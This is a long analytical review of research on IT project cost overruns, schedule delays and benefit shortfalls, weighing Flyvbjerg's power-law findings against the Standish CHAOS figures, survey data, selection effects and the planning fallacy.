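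The evidence for an infinite mean is weak. According to the fitted curve, only about 100 of the 4,677 projects have ratios above 7.1, and fewer than 30 have ratios above 18.8. With 100 projects, the standard error of an exponent near 2 is about 0.1, so an estimate slightly below 2 could easily come from a distribution whose exponent is slightly above 2. In the bootstrap, the range within two standard deviations of the average exponent is 1.95 to 2.75, and the mean is finite across all but the bottom of that range.

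Whether the mean exists depends on how the curve behaves as the ratio grows without limit, so the range between 7.1 and 18.8 can't settle the question, although the team says that only this range does. For lower bounds beyond 18.8, the estimates were no longer below 2, but so few projects remain there that this doesn't prove much either.

The usual advice on choosing a lower bound doesn't settle whether the mean is finite either. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the largest 1 to 5 percent of the data and looking for a range in which the estimate stays steady. In the IT data, those percentages correspond to lower bounds between about 3.6 and 12. The mean turns from finite to infinite at a lower bound of 7.1, which falls between those values. An infinite mean is possible on these data, but the 2022 article doesn't establish it.

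The choice of lower bound probably also explains most of the gap between the 2022 index of 1.3 and the 2025 index of 1 or below. If a tail index of 1 held from a ratio of 1.0 upwards, half of all over-budget projects would cost more than twice their estimates, but only 26.5 percent did in the 2022 data. Unless the later data are very different, an index as low as 1 can therefore describe only a more distant part of the tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' 2026 paper gives a similar index, 0.97, for a mixed group of 10,399 projects. This is hardly separate confirmation, because about half of those projects are IT, and the far tail of a mixed group is determined by the project type with the fattest tail.

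### Small estimates, large sums and missing projects

A fat tail in the ratio of actual to estimated cost can come from the estimates as well as from the costs. Chen and Wang point out that if U is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, then 1/U has an infinite mean. If every project cost exactly 100 and its estimate was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, one project in ten would have an estimate below 10 and therefore a ratio above 10. One in a hundred would have a ratio above 100. The tail index of these ratios would be exactly 1.

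Real estimates are not that careless, but a few records in which the estimate covered only a first phase, or was missing a digit, would have the same effect. The estimate may have been the problem in the 1,500-dollar workflow job behind the ratio of 280. A postdoctoral researcher independently audited the team's data collection, which gives some protection against such errors. However, an audit of procedures might not catch an estimate that was recorded accurately but was too small from the start.

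That job also shows that an overrun can be extreme as a ratio but small in money. An organisation could have several such jobs a year and hardly notice. The overspend was less than a thousandth of one percent of the 56.5 billion dollar total cost of the projects in the sample.

Other projects in the same data show that extreme overruns can involve large sums. One private project cost 8.7 billion dollars, about 15 percent of all spending in the sample and 60 percent of private spending. No private project had a recorded estimate above 216 million dollars, so if the sample includes the estimate for this one, the project cost at least 40 times its estimate. The money lost to extreme overruns is therefore large, but much of it comes from a handful of projects, and one mistaken entry among them would change the total considerably.

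Mixing several groups of projects, each with its own bell curve and spread, can produce what looks like a power law. Small projects might be one such group if managers estimate them with less care. To check for this, Flyvbjerg and colleagues split the data in several ways and looked for differences between the tails.

| How the team split the projects | p-value for a difference |
|---|---|
| Small, medium and large estimates | 0.863 |
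| Short, medium and long duration | 0.933 |
| US government or participating firms | 0.648 |
| One project or several from the same organisation | 0.492 |
| Type of system | above 0.092 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and each size group and type group had its own fat tail. This answers the simplest version of the objection well. The tests are weaker evidence that the tails are the same, because each group contains only part of an already small number of extreme cases. They also can't account for differences that nobody recorded. Each size group may still mix well-estimated projects with badly estimated ones, or projects that kept their original scope with others that doubled it.

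Cancelled projects are a bigger gap, because they may be missing from the tail, the part of the curve in dispute. A board that stops a project at four times its budget removes a case that might have reached ten times. In *How to identify risky IT projects*, written for practitioners, software researcher Magne Jørgensen of the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway estimates that 10 to 20 percent of IT projects are never completed or bring clients little or no benefit. If 10 percent of projects were cancelled, about 520 would be missing from the data, which includes 4,677 projects. That is more than the 495 on which the power law is based. Some of the cancelled projects would have been heading for extreme overruns, while others probably stopped early and cheaply for reasons unrelated to cost. The tail for all projects that organisations start could therefore differ noticeably from the tail for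 those they finish.

Jørgensen also describes a typical distribution of software overruns that is skewed to the right with a thick tail. In it, 30 percent of projects overrun by 100 percent or more, and the worst fifth account for 80 percent of the total overrun. This supports the same general shape with a source outside the Flyvbjerg group. However, the share of projects that at least doubled their budgets is nearly three times the 10.6 percent in the 2022 data, so the two sources differ on how common large overruns are. A skewed distribution also need not be a power law.

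No independent team appears to have published a reanalysis of the 2022 data. Chen and Wang cite the result as an example of an infinite-mean model, saying that the tail "can have" an index of 1 or below, but they do not refit the curve. Other researchers could request the US government's records again, compare the power law and the lognormal above 2.0, and check each estimate behind the largest ratios.

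## Delays and missing benefits in IT projects

Extreme delays are rarer than extreme cost overruns. Some organisations in the 2022 IT dataset also recorded planned and actual duration or effort (staff time). Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted power laws to the ratios of actual to planned values, using the same method as for cost. The tail index in the table is the density exponent minus one.

| Measure | Projects | Lower bound | Density exponent | Tail index | Share left when the ratio doubles (percent) |
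|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4,677 | 2.00 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 41 |
| Effort | 158 | 1.49 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 33 |
| Schedule | 962 | 1.08 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 20 |

Delays have a tail index of 2.3, which means that of 100 projects that took more than four times as long as planned, about 20 took more than eight times as long. The equivalent number for cost is about twice as high. The index also means that delays have a finite mean and variance, so an IT department's average delay becomes a usable guide as its records grow.

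The exponents slightly overstate the difference between cost and schedule overruns because the fits start at different points. When the team fitted the cost curve from a ratio of 1.0, its exponent was 3.2, almost the same as for schedule. The difference appears only at larger overruns. Of 100 projects that went over budget, about 26 cost more than twice their estimates, 8 more than five times and 3 more than ten times. Of 100 projects that finished more than 8 percent late, 24 would take more than twice the planned time, 3 more than five times and fewer than 1 more than ten times, according to the fitted curve.

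Delays have a natural limit that spending does not. A two-year project would have to run for twenty years to take ten times as long as planned, and its owner would probably give up long before then. Managers can also add staff to protect a deadline, which turns a potential delay into a cost overrun.

The power-law fits for schedule and effort are much less secure than the one for cost. If half of the 158 projects with effort data lie above the lower bound, the standard error of the effort index is about 0.18, so its true value could well be the same as for cost. The team reports only that the p-values for schedule and effort were above 0.05, but the method's inventors reject a power law when the p-value is 0.1 or below. An earlier study by Little, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues review, found that 106 software projects at one company took twice as long as estimated on average. Little concluded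 that the ratios of actual to estimated time followed a lognormal distribution.

Cancelled projects are missing here too. In 1996 the UK's Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters ordered a system to replace paper benefit payments at 20,000 post offices by January 1999. According to *Double Whammy*, the project ended unfinished in May 1999, when it was forecast to go live three years late. That would have been a schedule overrun of about 2.1, but the project has no actual duration to record because the system never went live.

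### Ordinary lateness

Moderate delays are normal, even among projects that keep to their budgets. The typical public project in the 2012 study finished on budget but took 24 percent longer than planned. Budzier and Flyvbjerg call the 24 percent figure an average in their summary, but a median in their table. Cost outliers, whose median overrun was 130 percent, had a median delay of 41 percent, only 17 percentage points more than the typical project.

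The averages are similar for the 1,471 projects studied a year earlier in *Double Whammy*. The mean schedule overrun was 55 percent for all projects and 68 percent for the 17 percent with the worst cost overruns. If the two averages cover the same projects, the remaining 83 percent were about 52 percent late on average, even though they finished about 8 percent under budget on average. A minority of projects therefore causes the average cost overrun, while most projects are delayed. This suggests that nearly every IT project could use spare time in its schedule, but most would not need a large budget reserve.

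Public IT projects are late more often than private ones. McKinsey and Oxford Global Projects analysed more than 6,000 IT projects completed between 2001 and 2017. McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects* reports that more than 80 percent of the public projects overran their schedules, against about half of the private ones. The public projects also took longer, averaging 3.9 years compared with 2.4 years for private projects.

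A delay can be expensive even if the supplier absorbs the extra cost, because the owner has to wait for the benefits. In Germany, the Toll Collect consortium struggled to combine the software systems meant to charge heavy trucks for road use. Flyvbjerg and Budzier cite an estimate that the government lost more than $10 billion in revenue.

### The McKinsey and Oxford study

The main evidence on IT benefits comes from a 2012 study by McKinsey and Oxford's BT Centre for Major Programme Management, where Flyvbjerg and Budzier worked. *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value*, by Bloch, Blumberg and Laartz, drew on a database of more than 5,400 IT projects. On average, projects with initial budgets above $15 million ran 45 percent over budget and 7 percent over time, and delivered 56 percent less value than predicted. About half of these projects went far over budget.

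| Projects above 15 million dollars | Cost overrun (percent) | Schedule overrun (percent) | Benefit shortfall (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 66 | 33 | 17 |
| Other IT | 43 | 3.6 | 133 |
| All | 45 | 7 | 56 |

Bloch and colleagues do not explain how they measured value. A project that delivers nothing has a shortfall of 100 percent, so with an average shortfall of 133 percent, projects outside software must have delivered negative value on average. This is possible if "value" means benefits minus some kind of cost, such as the cost of running the system or of disruption after the switchover, but not if it means a count of users or transactions.

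If the study deducts the project's own cost when calculating value, it counts cost overruns twice. Suppose a company expects to spend 100 on a system that will bring in 180, for a net value of 80. The system brings in the full 180 but costs 145, so its net value is 35, which is 56 percent less than predicted. The numbers are invented, but they show that a 45 percent cost overrun could produce the whole 56 percent shortfall without any missing benefits.

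The rows of the table are also hard to reconcile. For the bottom row to be an average of the other two, software would have to make up about 9 percent of the projects based on the cost figures, 12 percent based on the schedule figures and 66 percent based on the benefit figures. Either the benefit data came from a very different mix of projects, or the study weighted its averages in different ways. Bloch and colleagues don't report how many projects had benefit data, which would help to settle this.

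McKinsey also has a commercial interest, because the article recommends "value assurance", an approach the firm sells to clients. The firm's web page for that service, *IT project optimization*, puts the share of large IT projects with substantial cost overruns at almost 90 percent, compared with half in its own study. This doesn't make the 56 percent wrong, but the Oxford researchers haven't published data on benefits in the detail that lets others dispute their cost findings. Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared forecast with actual benefits for their 2011 article but didn't print an average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked organisations for both figures when they built the 2022 dataset but reported no results. The McKinsey figure is a reason to suspect that large IT projects often fall short on benefits, but it is too poorly documented to show by how much.

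The later analysis of 6,000 projects of all sizes found a smaller benefit shortfall. McKinsey reports averages of 75 percent over budget, 46 percent over time and 39 percent less value than predicted. It describes these as averages for all projects in one passage, but only for projects that missed their targets in another. Under the second reading, if the 56 percent of projects that missed their benefit target fell short by 39 percent on average and the rest delivered exactly what they promised, the average shortfall for all projects would be about 22 percent. The first reading is more likely, because a cost overrun of 75 percent is close to the mean for all IT projects in the academic datasets.

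Hardly any of the public projects in the database had measured their benefits after completion. The 39 percent figure therefore describes private projects almost entirely, even though the article is about the public sector.

McKinsey claims that only one IT project in 200 delivers its intended benefits on time and within budget. Taken separately, 59 percent of projects are on budget, 47 percent are on time and 44 percent deliver the intended benefits. If these outcomes were independent, about 12 percent of projects, or 24 in 200, would meet all three targets. The share that meets both budget and schedule also looks suspiciously low. McKinsey puts it at one in 14, or 7 percent, when at least 6 percent must meet both if the 59 and 47 percent figures describe the same projects. Almost every project that kept to its budget would then have been late, and almost every punctual project would have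 gone over budget, yet Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that cost and schedule performance tend to go together. It is more likely that the analysts counted projects with missing data as failures or took the percentages from different groups of projects. Without the underlying counts, the one-in-200 figure is weak evidence.

### Is IT worse on benefits?

Flyvbjerg and Bester have the obvious figures to compare with McKinsey's. Their benefit data cover 786 public investments.

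| Type of project | Projects with benefit data | Actual benefits / forecast benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Bus rapid transit | 4 | 0.42 |
| Rail | 74 | 0.66 |
| Tunnels | 23 | 0.81 |
| Dams | 84 | 0.89 |
| Power plants | 23 | 0.94 |
| Bridges | 26 | 0.96 |
| Roads | 532 | 0.96 |
| Buildings | 20 | 0.99 |

McKinsey's shortfalls correspond to ratios of 0.44 in the first study and 0.61 in the second. Taken at face value, these ratios make IT worse than rail and far worse than roads or buildings. Only the four bus lines have a ratio as low.

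But the two sources measure benefits differently. Flyvbjerg and Bester recorded benefits in whatever unit the planners had chosen, which for a railway is the number of passengers in the first year. McKinsey's later analysis uses "cashable" benefits, meaning money saved or earned. A payroll system that every employee uses from the first day would score 1.0 on a count of users, but close to zero on cash if the company kept all its payroll clerks. Railways might also look much worse if researchers measured profits instead of passengers.

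Some older studies counted the functions that IT projects delivered. *Double Whammy* includes two of them. In a survey of 412 project managers by Sauer and colleagues, projects delivered an average of 7 percent less than planned. In Eveleens and Verhoef's analysis of one organisation, projects delivered an average of 10 percent more than planned. These results look far better than McKinsey's, but delivering a function is only a step towards a benefit. Project managers also have an incentive to remember their work as complete.

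Nobody has yet measured benefits in the same way for IT and other kinds of project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' comparison of 23 project types covers only cost risk. IT may be worse on benefits, but the available data can't show it.

### Government portfolios in 2025 and 2026

Official reports are more recent than the academic data, but they mostly cover unfinished projects. NISTA (2026), the UK authority that oversees major government projects, listed 22 information and communication technology projects at the end of March 2026, down from 28 a year earlier. They have a combined whole-life cost of 42.5 billion pounds and take 10.7 years on average. Departments put the projects' monetised benefits at 51.3 billion pounds, but this is mostly a forecast because the projects are still running. If the monetised benefits fell short by 17 percent, they would only equal the costs, and any net gain would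 have to come from benefits the departments had not expressed in money.

NISTA also rates each project's chances of meeting its objectives on time and within cost, assuming its current risks don't change. Of the 189 projects of all kinds in the portfolio, 29 were rated green, 109 amber and 34 red. The official in charge of the project provides the published rating, unless NISTA has recently reviewed or supported the project and provides its own. In April 2026 NISTA cut the portfolio to about 80 projects, so a change in next year's ratings may have little to do with performance.

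Australia publishes similar ratings for digital projects alone. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Major Digital Projects Report 2026* (2026) covers 103 projects at 43 agencies, with combined budgets of more than 9.7 billion Australian dollars. Among projects in the top two tiers, 60 percent had a delivery confidence of "medium-high" or "high", the same share as in 2025. Pollock's news article *DTA* (2026) adds that these projects' share of investment rose from 52.9 to 69.5 percent. The agency's *How the Australian Government's digital projects are performing* (2026) reports that the share of investment in projects with "medium-low" or "low" confidence fell from 25.0 to 6.5 percent. Since the proportion of well-rated projects stayed the same, the improvement probably comes from a few large projects that earned better ratings, entered the portfolio or left it. Agencies commonly blamed low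 confidence on schedule pressure and slippage, which fits the evidence that IT projects run late more often than over budget.

In the United States, GAO found in 2025 that 14 of 24 large defence IT programmes had changed their planned cost or schedule since January 2023. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite older data from the federal IT dashboard, in which only 35 percent of the Defense Department's IT projects were within budget in fiscal year 2020. Neither the American figures nor the British and Australian ratings compare the benefits of finished systems with the forecasts used to approve them.

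### Why benefits go unmeasured

Measuring a benefit shortfall requires a baseline, and many organisations don't keep one. The Oxford researchers asked about 200 private organisations for data for *Double Whammy*, and 20 took part. Several others were interested but had no records of what they had planned and achieved. Some participants could supply only cost and schedule data.

In the UK, evaluation is compulsory for major government projects, but a review in April 2025 found good evaluation plans for only 34 percent of them. The rest had a total cost of 456 billion pounds. The Evaluation Task Force's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026) describes the response. Departments must now publish the business cases of major projects, including their evaluation plans, and enter their evaluations in a public registry. This should at least preserve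 the baselines. The task force plans to report on the results by March 2028.

Even with a baseline, it can be hard to tell how much of an improvement the system caused. According to *Benefits Management*, a book on the returns from IT, better business performance usually comes from new technology combined with new ways of working. If a hospital group installs a patient record system and reorganises its clinics in the same year, either change could explain shorter waiting times. Some benefits also depend on outsiders, such as suppliers who have to start sending their orders electronically.

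Often nobody is responsible for checking whether a project delivered its benefits. The project team breaks up once the system goes live, while the savings, if any, appear later in the budgets of other departments, which may hardly have been involved. Bloch and colleagues describe a bank whose finance department joined a project only a few months before the launch, and then needed changes that cost more than $8 million and delayed the project by three months. The UK government has tried to assign responsibility by including evaluation in the appointment letters of the officials who lead its major projects. This helps only if the same official, or a successor who cares about the evaluation, is still there when the benefits are due.

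Projects also change their aims. McKinsey argues that this is worse in government, where a new minister may want something different from the same system, but it happens in companies too. Emirates Bank decided in 2006 to revamp parts of its core banking system and started the project after a year of planning. In the summer of 2007 it announced a merger with the National Bank of Dubai, so the system had to serve both banks. The original benefit forecast was for Emirates Bank alone, which had ceased to exist by the time the system went live. Flyvbjerg and Budzier count the project as a success because it finished only 7 percent late and 18 percent over its initial estimate, although the merger had doubled the project's size.

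## The view that the record of IT projects is overstated

The most quoted figures on IT failure are older than the datasets of Flyvbjerg's group and much worse documented. In 1994 the Standish Group, an American research company, surveyed IT executives and published the results as the CHAOS report, since reissued as *Chaos Report* (2014). The company classed 16 percent of projects as successful, about 31 percent as outright failures, and the remaining 53 percent as "challenged", meaning late, over budget or short of planned functions. The average reported cost overrun was 189 percent.

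Researchers who doubt such figures accept that IT projects overrun. They argue that the usual overrun is moderate, and that much of it comes from how people choose, define and count projects rather than from bad estimating or management.

### The CHAOS figures

In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (2006), Jørgensen and Moløkken found that Standish had described its 189 percent figure in three contradictory ways. In one description, challenged projects cost on average 189 percent more than their estimates, a ratio of 2.89. In another, they cost 189 percent of their estimates, a ratio of 1.89. In the third, the average also includes cancelled projects, but Standish does not explain how to calculate an overrun for a project that never finished. Of the 50 web documents that the two researchers sampled, half gave the higher ratio and half the lower, and only three said explicitly that the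 figure covered challenged projects alone.

Standish had also published the share of projects in each band of overrun. Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average overrun from those shares and got about 89 percent, so Standish may have misread its own result. The lower figure is still high, and if the successful projects finished exactly on budget, the average overrun for all completed projects would be about 68 percent.

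The sample is a more serious problem. Standish later said it had contacted a random sample of top IT executives, "asking them to share failure stories", and had collected most of its 365 responses that way. Responses gathered like this can't show how common failures are, though they may describe them well. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how Standish selected its projects, the company replied that answering would be like giving away its business for free.

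Standish's later surveys put the average overrun at 142 percent in 1996, 69 percent in 1998, 45 percent in 2000 and 43 percent in 2002. Jørgensen and Moløkken doubted that the industry had improved so fast, and suggested that the samples had become more representative. Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, told the software news site InfoQ that the 1996 results had worried the company enough that it held them back while it investigated. He attributed the change to real shifts in software development. Failures had risen from 31 to 40 percent in the two years to 1996, possibly because companies had started to cancel their worst projects before the overruns grew. Nobody outside Standish can check whether the samples or the projects changed.

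In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and found that the resulting figures did not reflect how the projects had gone. Standish calls a project successful if it meets its original targets, so a manager can make a project count as successful by padding the estimate. Suppose two departments each spend 100 on identical systems, but the first estimated 95 and the second 150. Standish would class the first project as challenged and the second as successful, although the first department's estimate was far more accurate. Eveleens and Verhoef argue that the definitions corrupt estimating practice and that an average of forecasts with unknown biases is meaningless.

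Their last point also applies, though less strongly, to the 2022 IT dataset. It pools estimates from hundreds of organisations, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues at least knew that most of the estimates contained little contingency. The CHAOS average can't be defended in this way, and it has also done some harm. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a report that used the supposed industry average of 189 percent to excuse a project's 146 percent overrun.

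### Surveys with smaller overruns

Academic surveys report smaller overruns. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that 60 to 80 percent of projects ran over on effort, schedule or both, with average overruns of 30 to 40 percent. Jørgensen and Moløkken later compared the CHAOS report with three surveys from 1984, 1988 and 1992, which found average cost overruns of 34, 33 and 33 percent.

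That agreement is weaker than it looks. According to the literature review by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the 1992 survey measured staff time rather than money. They also list the 1984 survey by Jenkins and colleagues as finding a cost overrun of 66.7 percent and an effort overrun of 36 percent. One side may have misread the survey, or the two sides may have quoted averages for different groups of projects. But other studies in the same list found average cost overruns of 10, 25 and 28 percent, so a figure of around 30 percent doesn't depend on the Jenkins survey.

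The most favourable survey is Sauer, Gemino and Reich's *The Impact of Size and Volatility on IT Project Performance* (2007). They asked 412 experienced British project managers about their projects. On average, the projects went 13 percent over budget and 20 percent over schedule, and delivered 7 percent less than planned.

| Type of project | Share (percent) |
|---|---|
| Abandoned | 9 |
| Well over budget | 5 |
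| Well over schedule | 18 |
| Close to all targets | 60 |
| Better than planned on budget and scope | 7 |

About two-thirds of the projects did well, whereas Standish had reported that about two-thirds failed or were challenged. The managers were describing their own work, which probably made the results look better. Sauer and colleagues present the results as a benchmark for experienced managers rather than as an industry average.

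Large projects did much worse than small ones in the survey. A quarter of projects needing up to 24 person-months of work underperformed. The share rose to half for projects of 500 to 1,000 person-months and to three-quarters for those of 1,000 to 2,400. Sauer and colleagues found no successes above 2,400 person-months, which is 200 years of work for one person.

An average overrun of 30 percent in these surveys is also compatible with the 80 percent in the 2022 dataset, because small surveys tend to miss the projects with the most extreme overruns. According to the power-law fit, the 1.3 percent of projects that cost more than ten times their estimates contribute between 0.36 and 0.57 to the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost, which is 1.8. (The lower figure comes from cutting the curve off at 280, the largest ratio in the data.) Without those projects, the mean ratio would be between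 1.25 and 1.46, an overrun of 25 to 46 percent. The largest cost overrun that Flyvbjerg and colleagues list for the Jenkins survey is about 525 percent, a ratio of roughly 6.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

A buyer who picks the lowest estimate tends to see overruns even if the estimators have no bias. Suppose a system would cost 100 whoever built it, and three suppliers each estimate the cost at 80, 100 or 120, with equal probability. Their estimates are right on average, but the lowest is 80 in 19 of the 27 combinations. Across all 27, the system costs on average 1.17 times the winning estimate. With ten suppliers, the average ratio would be about 1.25.

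The winning bid tends to come from a company that underestimated the work, which economists call the winner's curse. In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) calculate that a software company competing with a handful of others may need to add about 15 percent to its time estimate to compensate.

The effect gets worse if suppliers who know little about a project also bid low. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which 35 software companies bid for the same project. The 17 that had taken part in a preliminary study, and knew more about the work, bid on average 70 percent more than the rest. A buyer who took the lowest bid would probably have hired a company that didn't understand the job. But the lowest bidder is sometimes better. When the researchers hired seven companies to build the same system, one estimated only 18 percent of the median time, then finished on schedule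 with good quality.

Jørgensen (2013), in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, tested the idea on software professionals who estimated a set of tasks and then completed them. Selection could account for much of the overrun. Evidence from real projects was also consistent with a large effect, but it allowed other explanations.

This can also happen without bidding. A board choosing between proposals favours those with low estimated costs and high estimated benefits, some of which look good only because of errors in the estimates. In *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) proved that when unbiased forecasts are used to select projects, the forecasts for the selected projects will be too optimistic on average. They then simulated the process with 461 proposed Swedish road and rail investments. They treated the listed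 costs and benefits as true, added random errors to create forecasts, and picked the 100 projects with the highest forecast benefit-cost ratios.

The selected projects overran by about 15 percent on average when errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, and by about 30 percent when it was 50 percent. Stronger competition increased the overruns, and a stricter hurdle for approval would too. Selection was still worthwhile, because the chosen projects were better on average than random ones. The size of the effect in IT is uncertain, since a company that approves nearly every proposal would be barely affected.

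Selecting low estimates fits the software surveys well, because it pushes the typical project moderately over budget, and most of the projects in those surveys went over. It fits the 2022 dataset badly, because the typical project there finished on budget, whereas the median ratio in the example with three suppliers is 1.25. Budget cuts may have hidden some overruns in the dataset, however. Selection also can't turn ordinary estimating errors into a project that costs ten times its budget. An overrun that large requires an enormous underestimate or a serious problem during the work.

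### Perfect estimates and small budgets

Projects can overrun on average even when estimators are right, if they estimate the most likely outcome rather than the mean. Jørgensen's *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias* gives the example of a project whose most likely duration is 162 working hours. Because large delays are possible but large savings are not, the median is 209 hours and the mean 236. A developer who estimates 162 hours has correctly given the most likely figure, which is what people often ask for. But across many such projects, about seven in ten would take longer than estimated, and the average ratio of actual to estimated duration would be 236/162, or 1.46. This is close to what the surveys found, even though the estimates involve no optimism.

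The estimates in the 2022 dataset were typically "most likely" figures as well, but half the projects finished at or below them, so in practice they were closer to median estimates. This explanation therefore also fits the surveys better than the 2022 dataset.

Jørgensen mainly criticizes researchers who divide the overrun by the actual cost or effort instead of the estimate. By that measure, someone who correctly estimated the mean of 236 hours would appear to have overestimated by 28 percent. Flyvbjerg's group divides by the estimate, as Jørgensen recommends for estimates of the mean.

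Any ratio, however, makes the same overspend look larger on a small budget. An overspend of 50,000 gives a ratio of 6.0 on a budget of 10,000 but only 1.05 on a budget of 1 million. Ratios are also lopsided, because costs can't fall below zero but can rise without limit. If two projects are each estimated at 100 and cost 50 and 200, both estimates were wrong by a factor of two, in opposite directions, but the mean ratio is 1.25. Jørgensen suggests using the logarithm of the ratio where large errors are likely, so that halving and doubling cancel out.

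That is a fairer way to judge an estimator, but it doesn't help the owner, who budgeted 200 for the two projects and paid 250. Small budgets also don't explain much of the record for public projects in the 2022 dataset, because those projects together cost about 1.8 times their combined estimates.

### Counting a different project

Buyers often change what they want after approving a project. Suppose a board approves 100 for a system, then asks for extra functions that the supplier prices at 40, and the final bill is 150. The bill is 1.5 times the approved budget, but only about 1.07 times the 140 price of the system the board ordered. According to *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, an appendix to a book on overruns, a project with a large overrun is almost never exactly the one first costed. The appendix still counts the whole difference as an overrun, because the owner spent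 more than the approved budget.

Both ways of counting are reasonable. A finance ministry needs the 1.5 figure, but the sceptics are right that it is a poor measure of how well the supplier could estimate. Judging that requires the 1.07 figure.

The average effect of scope changes on overruns is harder to estimate. In the survey by Sauer and colleagues, projects had about three scope changes each, and each change was associated with extra spending of 1.1 percent of the budget. Three changes would therefore correspond to roughly 3 percentage points of the 13 percent average overrun. This is only a rough guide, because the managers counted changes regardless of their size.

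But changes of scope can also hide overruns, because a team that runs short of money may drop functions to stay within budget. The projects in the same survey delivered 93 percent of their planned scope for 113 percent of the planned cost. If cost is proportional to scope, they cost about 1.22 times as much as planned for what they delivered. Correcting for scope therefore makes their record worse, though it improves the record of projects that deliver more than planned.

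### Grouping projects by size

Many studies report that bigger projects overrun more, but some of them would have found this even if size had no effect on overruns. Four invented projects illustrate this.

| Project | Estimated cost | Actual cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| B | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |
| C | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
| D | 200 | 400 | 2.0 |

Grouping the projects by estimated cost shows no link between size and overrun, since the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost is 1.25 both for A and B and for C and D. Grouping them by actual cost shows a link, since the two small projects, A and C, cost half their estimates and the two large ones, B and D, cost double. This link comes entirely from the grouping, because overruns help make a project's actual cost large.

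Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham (2012), in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?*, found that published studies measuring size by actual cost reported larger percentage overruns for larger projects, while those using estimated cost reported smaller overruns or no difference. Estimated cost is also a biased measure. If two projects both cost 100 but were estimated at 50 and 200, the one classed as smaller overran and the one classed as larger came in under budget.

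This weakens some of the evidence both for and against the view that larger projects are riskier. Sauer and colleagues found that total effort was the best predictor of trouble and budget the worst. If the managers reported the effort they actually used, part of that difference is an artefact, and the risk of large projects is overstated. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found similar tails for small and large projects, but they grouped projects by estimate, which could have concealed a real increase in risk with size. Jørgensen and colleagues don't rule out such an increase, because controlled experiments suggest that people underestimate larger tasks more, though those experiments were limited to small tasks.

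### Errors in the other direction

Flyvbjerg's group suspects that the true record is worse than its data indicate, because the firms that shared their data are probably better run than average and the dataset omits cancelled projects.

Cancelled projects may have a modest direct effect on average spending. In the survey by Sauer and colleagues, managers abandoned 9 percent of projects. If all projects had equal budgets and each abandoned one had spent its whole budget, the lost money would add about 10 percentage points to the average overrun of the completed projects. If each had spent half, it would add about 5 points. The real figure could be higher, because the abandoned projects were larger than the other underperforming ones and some had presumably overspent before they ended.

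Teams can also meet an estimate by cutting quality. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report an experiment in which programmers made more errors when given an estimate 40 percent below what their earlier work suggested. Such a project may finish on budget but leave the owner to pay for repairs later as maintenance, which the cost ratio excludes. When one company gave project leaders a bonus for accurate estimates, the leaders made their estimates more accurate by raising them and then using up the extra time.

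### Which corrections could be measured

If selecting projects for their low estimates contributes to overruns, the overruns should be largest where many suppliers competed and the winner bid far below the rest. This effect would be fairly easy to measure if buyers kept the losing bids. Projects that an organisation must carry out, for example because of a new law, would make a useful comparison, since nobody chose them for their low estimates.

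An owner could measure the effect of scope changes by recording the price of each change when approving it, and by counting both the functions delivered and those added. Counting the functions in the approved plan would also give researchers a measure of project size that doesn't depend on the estimate or the final cost. Asking estimators for a P50 would remove the confusion over "most likely" figures.

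Jørgensen (2025), in *Analyzing and interpreting software development cost estimation error*, adds that the recorded actual cost may be wrong. Staff might, for instance, charge their hours to another project that still has money. Auditors could check a sample of timesheets for this and find out what cancelled projects had spent, at least in organisations that keep accounts for each project.

The bias from firms that refuse to take part is much harder to correct. More volunteers would not remove it, because they may differ from the firms that still refuse. Correcting it would require compulsory reporting. US federal agencies have to report on their IT projects, but private companies generally do not.

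## The view that planners are too optimistic

A buyer who picks the lowest estimate can expect an overrun even if every estimator is unbiased. But psychologists have found that most people are too optimistic about their own work. In experiments on everyday tasks, people usually finish later than they predicted, even though they are not competing for a contract. Researchers who blame IT overruns on optimism think project planners make the same honest mistake on much more expensive projects.

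### The planning fallacy

The view that planners are too optimistic comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US defence research agency that they published more widely in 1979. They argued that people take the inside view, predicting from the details of the case even when these are scanty and unreliable, and give too little weight to how similar cases turned out. Scientists and writers, for example, keep underestimating how long their projects will take despite years of missing their own schedules.

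According to Kahneman and Tversky, planners who ignore the record of past projects err towards optimism, rather than equally in both directions, because a plan can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is normal. Suppose a software project faces 20 independent problems, each with a 5 percent chance of occurring. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, so the plan will probably go wrong even if the planners had good reason to dismiss each problem. Planners who add an allowance for slippage tend to add too little, because they start from the original figure and don't move far enough away from it.

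Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishful thinking plays a part, but wrote that the fallacy often occurs even when people are penalized for underestimating. If so, planners aren't simply saying what benefits them. However, Kahneman and Tversky gave no data for this claim, and the only study of planners they cited was a 1970 study in which engineers underestimated repair times at power stations.

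The two psychologists also expected the fallacy to get worse when a problem seems unique. A problem can seem unique because someone knows it in detail or is deeply involved in it, or because of how a question is worded. An expert asked what a new product will cost to develop will probably break it down into components. If asked instead by what percentage the product will exceed its budget, the expert is more likely to think of how far other products exceeded theirs.

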